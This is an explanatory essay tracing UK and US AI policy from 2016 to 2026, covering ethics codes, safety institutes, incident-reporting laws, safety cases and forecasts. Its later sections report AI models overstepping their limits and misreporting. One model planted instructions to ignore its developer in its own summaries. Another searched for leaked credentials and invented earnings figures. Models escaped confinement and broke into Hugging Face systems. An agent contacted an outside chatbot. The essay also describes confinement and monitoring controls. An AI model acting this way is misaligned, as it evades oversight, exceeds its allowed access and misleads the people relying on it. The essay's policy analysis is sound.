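Several companies had already written ethical principles for AI, and the committee doubted that they would all be effective. When it asked Timothy Lanfear of the chipmaker Nvidia how the company made sure that its staff knew and followed its principles, he struggled to answer and said that, as a technologist, "it is not my core thinking". The committee proposed a single code for companies and public bodies in every sector. It suggested five principles as a starting point:

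1. People should develop AI for the common good and the benefit of humanity.
2. AI should be intelligible and fair.
3. Nobody should use AI to weaken the privacy or data rights of a person, family or community.
4. Every citizen has a right to the education they need to flourish alongside AI.
5. Nobody should give AI the autonomous power to hurt, destroy or deceive human beings.

The fifth principle is the only one that directly concerns human control. Taken literally, it would forbid fully autonomous weapons, on which the committee had just declined to take a position. It might even forbid driverless cars, which can hurt people without a human instructing them to. The peers presumably meant something narrower, but they did not explain the principle, so a company would have had to guess what it ruled out.

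The principle also concerns power that people choose to give a machine, whereas Bostrom and others feared a machine that gets power nobody meant to give it. A developer could follow the principle and still build such a machine by mistake. The word "deceive" is more useful, because people who supervise an AI system rely on what it shows them, and a system that could mislead them might pass every safety test. A developer who took this part seriously would have had to test whether a system was capable of deception, which few people were doing in 2018.

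The code was to be voluntary at first. The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation could check whether companies were following it and, in extreme cases, withdraw its seal of approval. Mike Lynch, a technology entrepreneur, had told the committee that only the law, not voluntary measures, could work because people disagreed about what was acceptable. The committee partly addressed this objection by suggesting that the code might later become the basis for legislation.

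A British code would not bind developers elsewhere, so the committee also asked the government to hold a global summit in London by the end of 2019 to agree on a common ethical framework. The committee thought the alternative was an arms race in which countries might disregard safety to get ahead. That concern applies to general AI at least as strongly as to narrow AI. Of the committee's proposals, the summit might have done the most to reduce long-term risk, though the peers did not give that risk as a reason for holding it.

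The committee also had a commercial motive. The UK could not match American or Chinese investment, so the committee wanted it to specialise in ethical AI, where it had strong universities, law firms and civic institutions. UK Parliament's *UK can lead the way on ethical AI, says Lords committee* describes putting ethics at the centre of AI as the best way for the country to get the economic benefits.

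### The government's response

Greg Clark, now the business secretary, had agreed as science minister in 2015 to a robotics council that the government never set up. His department presented the formal reply, the UK Government's *Government response to House of Lords Artificial Intelligence Select Committee’s Report* (2018). In a covering letter, Gyimah and James (2018), the ministers for science and for digital industries, called the committee's report timely and "well-informed". Henley later told the Lords that the reply had come "within the appropriate number of weeks", although it had missed the two-month target.

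According to WiredGov's *Government’s response to the Lords Select Committee AI report* (2018), the reply broadly supported the recommendations and highlighted what ministers had already done. Ministers relied on the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, the Office for AI and the AI Council to make the UK a world leader. Computer Weekly's *Government welcomes Lords AI report, vaunts industrial strategy* (2018) similarly put the industrial strategy in its headline.

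All three bodies came from that strategy, which ministers had published five months before the committee reported. The peers had deliberately built their proposals around these bodies, so ministers could easily agree with them, but this also made the committee's influence hard to judge. Ministers responded more warmly to the peers than to the MPs, who had asked for more that was new, including a commission they did not get.

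The committee did not ask ministers to do anything about long-term risk, so they could have accepted all 74 of its conclusions and recommendations and still had no policy on general AI.

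## What became of the recommendations and forecasts, 2017 to 2026

The three White House recommendations that came closest to addressing long-term risk were that officials report regularly on milestones in AI, that companies keep the government informed of their progress, and that professionals build a mature field of AI safety engineering. The officials behind the report left office in January 2017. Over the next ten years, other people partly carried out each recommendation, mostly in response to AI systems that did not exist in 2016.

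### Reports on milestones

The National Science and Technology Council had assigned monitoring to its own AI subcommittee. The council revised its research plan in 2019 and 2023 but never began publishing regular updates on milestones. Recommendation 10 let the subcommittee report privately to senior officials, so it may have done more monitoring than the public saw.

Stanford University did more of this work publicly. Its AI Index has come out almost every year since 2017, and the first edition listed tasks at which machines had equalled people. The Index grew out of the One Hundred Year Study, not Recommendation 10. Stanford had begun the study before the workshops, and the White House cited it.

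In late 2023, the Biden administration responded to ChatGPT and similar systems by setting up the US AI Safety Institute within the Commerce Department. It was the first federal body whose specific job was to test the most capable models. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025.

Companies now set the AI milestones with the clearest consequences. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, sorts dangerous abilities into levels and ties safeguards to each. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra was the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, such a model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. OpenAI must add stronger safeguards when a model reaches this level. Unlike the 2016 report,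 OpenAI's rule specifies what to do when AI reaches a milestone, but the company wrote the rule, decides when a model has reached the level, and can change both the rule and that decision.

### What companies must tell governments

Recommendation 12, on briefings from industry, had no legal force, but in October 2023 President Biden issued an executive order that used the Defense Production Act of 1950 to require companies to report on the training and safety testing of their largest models. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office.

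The main duties now in force come from California and the European Union. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a governance framework explaining how its practices fit both. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, in effect since January 2026, gives developers of the most advanced models 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, and 24 hours to alert the authorities if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Such incidents include a loss of control that injures or kills someone, and a model deceiving its developer to get round controls if this shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay. New York will require faster reporting, within 72 hours, from 1 January 2027, as The Paypers reported in November 2026 in *New York RAISE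 Act*.

Fei-Fei Li connects the California law to the workshops. She co-chaired the Palo Alto meeting in 2016 and was one of three leaders of the state's expert group on frontier AI, whose June 2025 report influenced the law. But the group was responding to the language models of the 2020s, and the state would have had the same reasons to act without the workshops.

These laws also differ from Recommendation 12. The council wanted companies to say which milestones they might reach soon, whereas companies file incident reports after something has gone wrong. California comes closest to the recommendation by requiring large developers to send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. A company may use a model internally for months before the public hears of it. OpenAI's framework covers internal use only in some cases, where the risk is that a model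 evades human oversight.

Many worrying events fall below the legal thresholds. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) describes several that OpenAI made public in September 2026. An unreleased model in the Astra family wrote instructions into summaries of its own work, including directions to ignore messages from its developer. OpenAI found 27 such summaries. Another model searched public code for leaked passwords and other credentials, and invented earnings figures when it could not get the real ones. The earliest incident happened in October 2025, 11 months before OpenAI disclosed it.

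OpenAI now promises to publish simple cases within six business days and cases that need a minor investigation within 12. Complex cases take longer. Kai Chen, a research lead on its alignment team, told Fried and Sabin that no industry-wide framework with explicit disclosure standards existed, so the company was acting voluntarily. That is compatible with the California law, which requires companies to report grave incidents to officials but does not require them to publish lesser ones.

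In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that four outside organisations, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, would examine its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* asks governments for common transparency rules and for stronger public institutions to test models before release. The White House had asked for neither in 2016. Still, a company that invites an assessor can later withdraw access, and Recommendation 12 had the same weakness.

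### Safety cases

The 2016 report suggested that builders of aircraft and power plants could teach AI engineers "how to build a safety case". A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It starts with a claim, such as "this platform will not expose its crew to unacceptable risk", divides it into smaller claims, and supports each with tests or calculations. Britain has required safety cases for offshore oil platforms since the early 1990s, after a fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people.

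*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed the method for the most advanced models. It argued that developers should be able to explain why they think a system is safe enough to develop or deploy, meaning it does not pose an unacceptable risk. In September 2026, OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that structured safety documentation should be required before anyone continues a frontier reinforcement learning run, in which a model improves by trial and reward. The company called full safety cases "an aspirational north star", because each new level of capability brings complex behaviour that aviation and nuclear engineers do not face.

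In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out layers of safeguards for research, use by staff and public release. A model and its safeguards must now pass a safety review before the model moves to the next stage. The council's strictest sentence in 2016 covered only deployment, whereas OpenAI's September guidelines cover training.

A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), could support such an argument. OpenAI does not yet trust alignment alone to prevent harm during research, so it also confines its models. It limits what each model may do, runs the work on a simulated computer separate from the real one, and cuts the whole cluster of machines off from the internet. It tests this confinement by having its strongest models repeatedly try to break out. A central system can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order, not counting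 the time people take to give it.

The company tightened these rules because it had failed to confine its models. In July 2026, during an internal test of hacking ability, OpenAI's models got past the controls meant to isolate them and broke into parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A research model that OpenAI did not plan to release was mainly responsible. On 20 September, another agent used a gap in the network settings to send questions to an outside chatbot. Monitoring software detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but the company took two and a half hours to stop the job, according to 日本時事新聞.

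Fried and Sabin reported that many security experts said basic controls would have prevented many of these incidents. That supports the council's claim that ordinary computer security is also good preparation for extreme risks. Chen accepted part of the criticism but said models had also improved faster than OpenAI expected.

Recommendation 19 has been only partly fulfilled, because AI safety now has specialists and common tests but no theory that reliably predicts what a new model will do. OpenAI credited the idea of safety cases to other safety-critical industries, where the council also found it. This shared source explains the resemblance better than White House influence does.

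### Britain's later bodies

In 2016 the MPs wanted a standing commission with a broad membership to set principles, advise on limits to AI's progress and involve the public. The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, which began work in 2018, did some of this work, such as tracking public attitudes to data and planning ways to check AI products. Peers urged the government in 2020 to give the centre a basis in law, but it never got one. In February 2024 the government renamed it the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit, by then part of the science department. The centre had not been permanent or independent, and advising on limits was not among its main tasks.

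The UK government launched the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The House of Lords Library, Parliament's research service for peers, describes two of its teams. One designs ways to stop AI systems from undermining human control, such as having people audit actions that a monitoring program has flagged as suspicious. The other funds research on aligning AI with people's intentions using little or no human supervision, which developed from the "scalable oversight" problem from 2016. A minister told the Lords in February 2026 that the institute had run more than 30 tests in a couple of months against "clear red lines", including self-replication and deception, according to Parallel Parliament's *Tuesday 3rd February 2026* (2026).

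This was the first British public body whose remit clearly included long-term risk. It has the technical staff that the proposed commission would have lacked, but not the lawyers, philosophers, campaigners and members of the public whom the MPs wanted to bring together. It can only advise. Ministers said in January 2025 that they intended to put it on a legal footing, but a year later they had not. Nobody has given it the proposed commission's most unusual task, which was to say whether some AI should not be built.

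The Bletchley summit resembled a global meeting that the 2018 Lords committee had asked for, to be held in London by the end of 2019. It took place four years after that deadline and dealt more with safety than with a common ethical code. Like the institute, it followed the arrival of ChatGPT, so the committee probably had little to do with it.

### How Parliament's attention moved

The Lords returned to AI in December 2020 with a short follow-up report from the Liaison Committee. Its main conclusions, according to UK Parliament's *No room for government complacency on artificial intelligence, says new Lords report* (2020), were that the government should coordinate its AI policy better and move from deciding on ethical principles to putting them into practice. Peers wanted a Cabinet committee to commission a five-year AI strategy. The government replied on 22 February 2021, according to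 UK Parliament's *Government response to AI in the UK* (2021). Ministers refused to create the committee but promised a strategy.

When peers debated the report in May 2022, six months before ChatGPT's release, Clement-Jones grouped its findings under trust, ethics and regulation, coordination, jobs, and Britain's place in the world. He had no heading for superintelligence, but he added a passage on autonomous weapons. He complained that there was still no comprehensive definition of a lethal autonomous weapon, although NATO had by then agreed definitions of "autonomous" and "automated" (Parallel Parliament, *AI in the UK (Liaison Committee Report)*, 2022).

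The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee (2024), which usually covers the media and the creative industries, ran the next large inquiry, on language models. It took existential risk more seriously than the 2018 committee had, but discussed it only briefly. Lord Strasburger, a Liberal Democrat, counted seven paragraphs on the subject out of the report's 259. He told the House that the committee had given the risk a "non-zero likelihood", ruled it out for the next three years and hoped that concern would decline as understanding grew. He replied that nobody gets a second chance with such a risk, so even a low probability justifies a substantial premium, as with fire insurance (Parallel Parliament, *Large Language Models and Generative AI (Communications and Digital Committee Report)*, 2024).

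The subject came up three times in January 2026. On 8 January, Lord Fairfax, a Conservative, asked the government to recognise superintelligence as an extinction threat, prevent its development in Britain, and seek an international ban. His request followed a warning from the head of MI5, the domestic security service, about AI that might evade human control. Baroness Cass feared there might be less than five years to act. Baroness Bennett of the Green Party was more sceptical, and spoke mainly about power cuts and unreliable data. Parallel Parliament (2026) has all three speeches. On 22 January, Baroness Ritchie asked what had become of the government's promise to consult and legislate on general AI and superintelligence (Parallel Parliament, *Thursday 22nd January 2026*, 2026).

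The third occasion was a debate on 29 January, secured by the Labour peer Lord Hunt of Kings Heath, about an international moratorium. Clement-Jones said that his committee had recommended the "Warnock approach" eight years earlier, but that "sadly it has not been followed". That description of the committee's recommendation is generous because, although its voluntary code put principles before law, as Mary Warnock's work had, the committee had not proposed a licensing authority or a limit on research, the parts of her work that mattered most to people worried about long-term risk.

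Clement-Jones had also changed his view of regulation. In 2018 his committee thought a general AI law inappropriate and preferred to rely on existing regulators. In Parallel Parliament's *Superintelligent AI* (2026), he argued that sector-by-sector rules on the use of AI could not work for a machine more intelligent than the regulator. He had joined a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely and the public supports it. He cited as a precedent the 1987 Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer. The protocol shows that rivals can agree quickly on a shared danger, but ozone-depleting chemicals had substitutes, and no country expected to gain a decisive lead by making more of them.

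Ministers had not gone as far as these peers. The government had promised binding rules for the most powerful models in July 2024, but Britain still had no law specific to AI when the House of Lords Library briefed peers for the first debate in January 2026. The science secretary, Liz Kendall, had told MPs in December 2025 that she was thinking more of action in specific areas than of one "all-encompassing bill". The same briefing reported that experts agreed AI could not yet undermine human control. In the Hugging Face break-in six months later, the models escaped confinement and attacked the company without being told to. OpenAI's staff contained the break-in, so it was not a lasting loss of control.

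### The 2016 forecasts

John Holdren and Megan Smith's forecast that general AI was very unlikely within 20 years runs until October 2036, so nobody can score it yet. Even then, one outcome cannot strictly refute a probability. But the forecast already looks overconfident. OpenAI has used 10,000 AI agents working together to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, and Astra can attack well-protected computer systems largely on its own. If people had known in 2016 that AI would do this within ten years, few would have called general AI "very unlikely" in the following ten.

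Opinion remains divided on when advanced AI will arrive. In the moratorium debate, Clement-Jones said many experts thought superintelligence possible within five to ten years, which would mean 2031 to 2036. A few days later, Lord Ranger, a Conservative, said most experts expected general AI between 2040 and 2045, "if at all", according to Westminster Brief. Both statements could be true, but a government that believed Ranger would have much less reason to act quickly.

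The same letter from Holdren and Smith predicted that machines would match and exceed people at more and more tasks. That has plainly happened.

The National Science and Technology Council also wrote that "a broad chasm" seemed to separate narrow AI from general AI, and it warned against extrapolating from success at one task to much broader ability. This proved a poor guide to how AI would develop. Language models start by learning a narrow task, predicting the next piece of a text. As engineers trained larger models, they found that the same model could translate, write software and answer questions about medicine. They made progress by extending a narrow solution, an approach that the council said had made little headway. The council described the evidence fairly in 2016, but it treated decades of failure as a sign that the approach would not work.

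It is harder to judge whether anything like a chasm remains. Bennett told peers that a growing number of experts thought language models would never reach human-level intelligence without a body. The council's definition requires only cognitive tasks, so a machine could meet it without performing physical ones. Her objection would still matter if a mind needs physical experience to reason well, and the definition includes no test that would settle this.

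The three kinds of milestone have fared differently:

- **Broader, less structured tasks.** AI has largely reached this in software, since one model can now write code, search for information and help with office work. No company has publicly shown a robot that equals a person at the full range of routine housework, which was the council's example.
- **One method where several were needed.** AI had reached this by 2022. Google DeepMind's Gato used a single network to play video games, caption pictures, chat and stack blocks with a robot arm. Clement-Jones mentioned its 604 "functions" in the debate that May.
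- **Transfer learning.** Google researchers reported an early success in November 2016, a month after the White House report. A system that had learned to translate Portuguese into English and English into Spanish could also translate Portuguese into Spanish, with no examples of that pair. Modern language models do this kind of thing routinely.

The researchers whom officials consulted had therefore chosen sensible signs of progress, and most of these signs appeared within six years. They did not work as an alarm, because no government had agreed to act when they appeared and each looked less impressive once it was familiar. The 2024 Lords report, as Strasburger quoted it, found no warning indicators for a rapid and uncontrollable rise in AI's capabilities.

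The council's warning that competition could make laboratories more secretive, and the public more worried, has proved the most accurate. In March 2023 OpenAI released GPT-4 without disclosing its size, its training data or the computing power used to train it, and gave competition as one reason. By 2026 some of the most important events involved models that nobody outside a company could examine, such as the unreleased model behind most of the Hugging Face break-in.

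Companies have meanwhile become more open about what goes wrong. They publish safety evaluations that had no equivalent in 2016, and OpenAI let the research groups METR and Redwood Research write their own reports on the break-in. The council did not foresee that a company might hide how it built a model and still report the model's misbehaviour. Public concern has also grown, but AI has become so much more capable that it is impossible to tell how much of the increase is due to secrecy.
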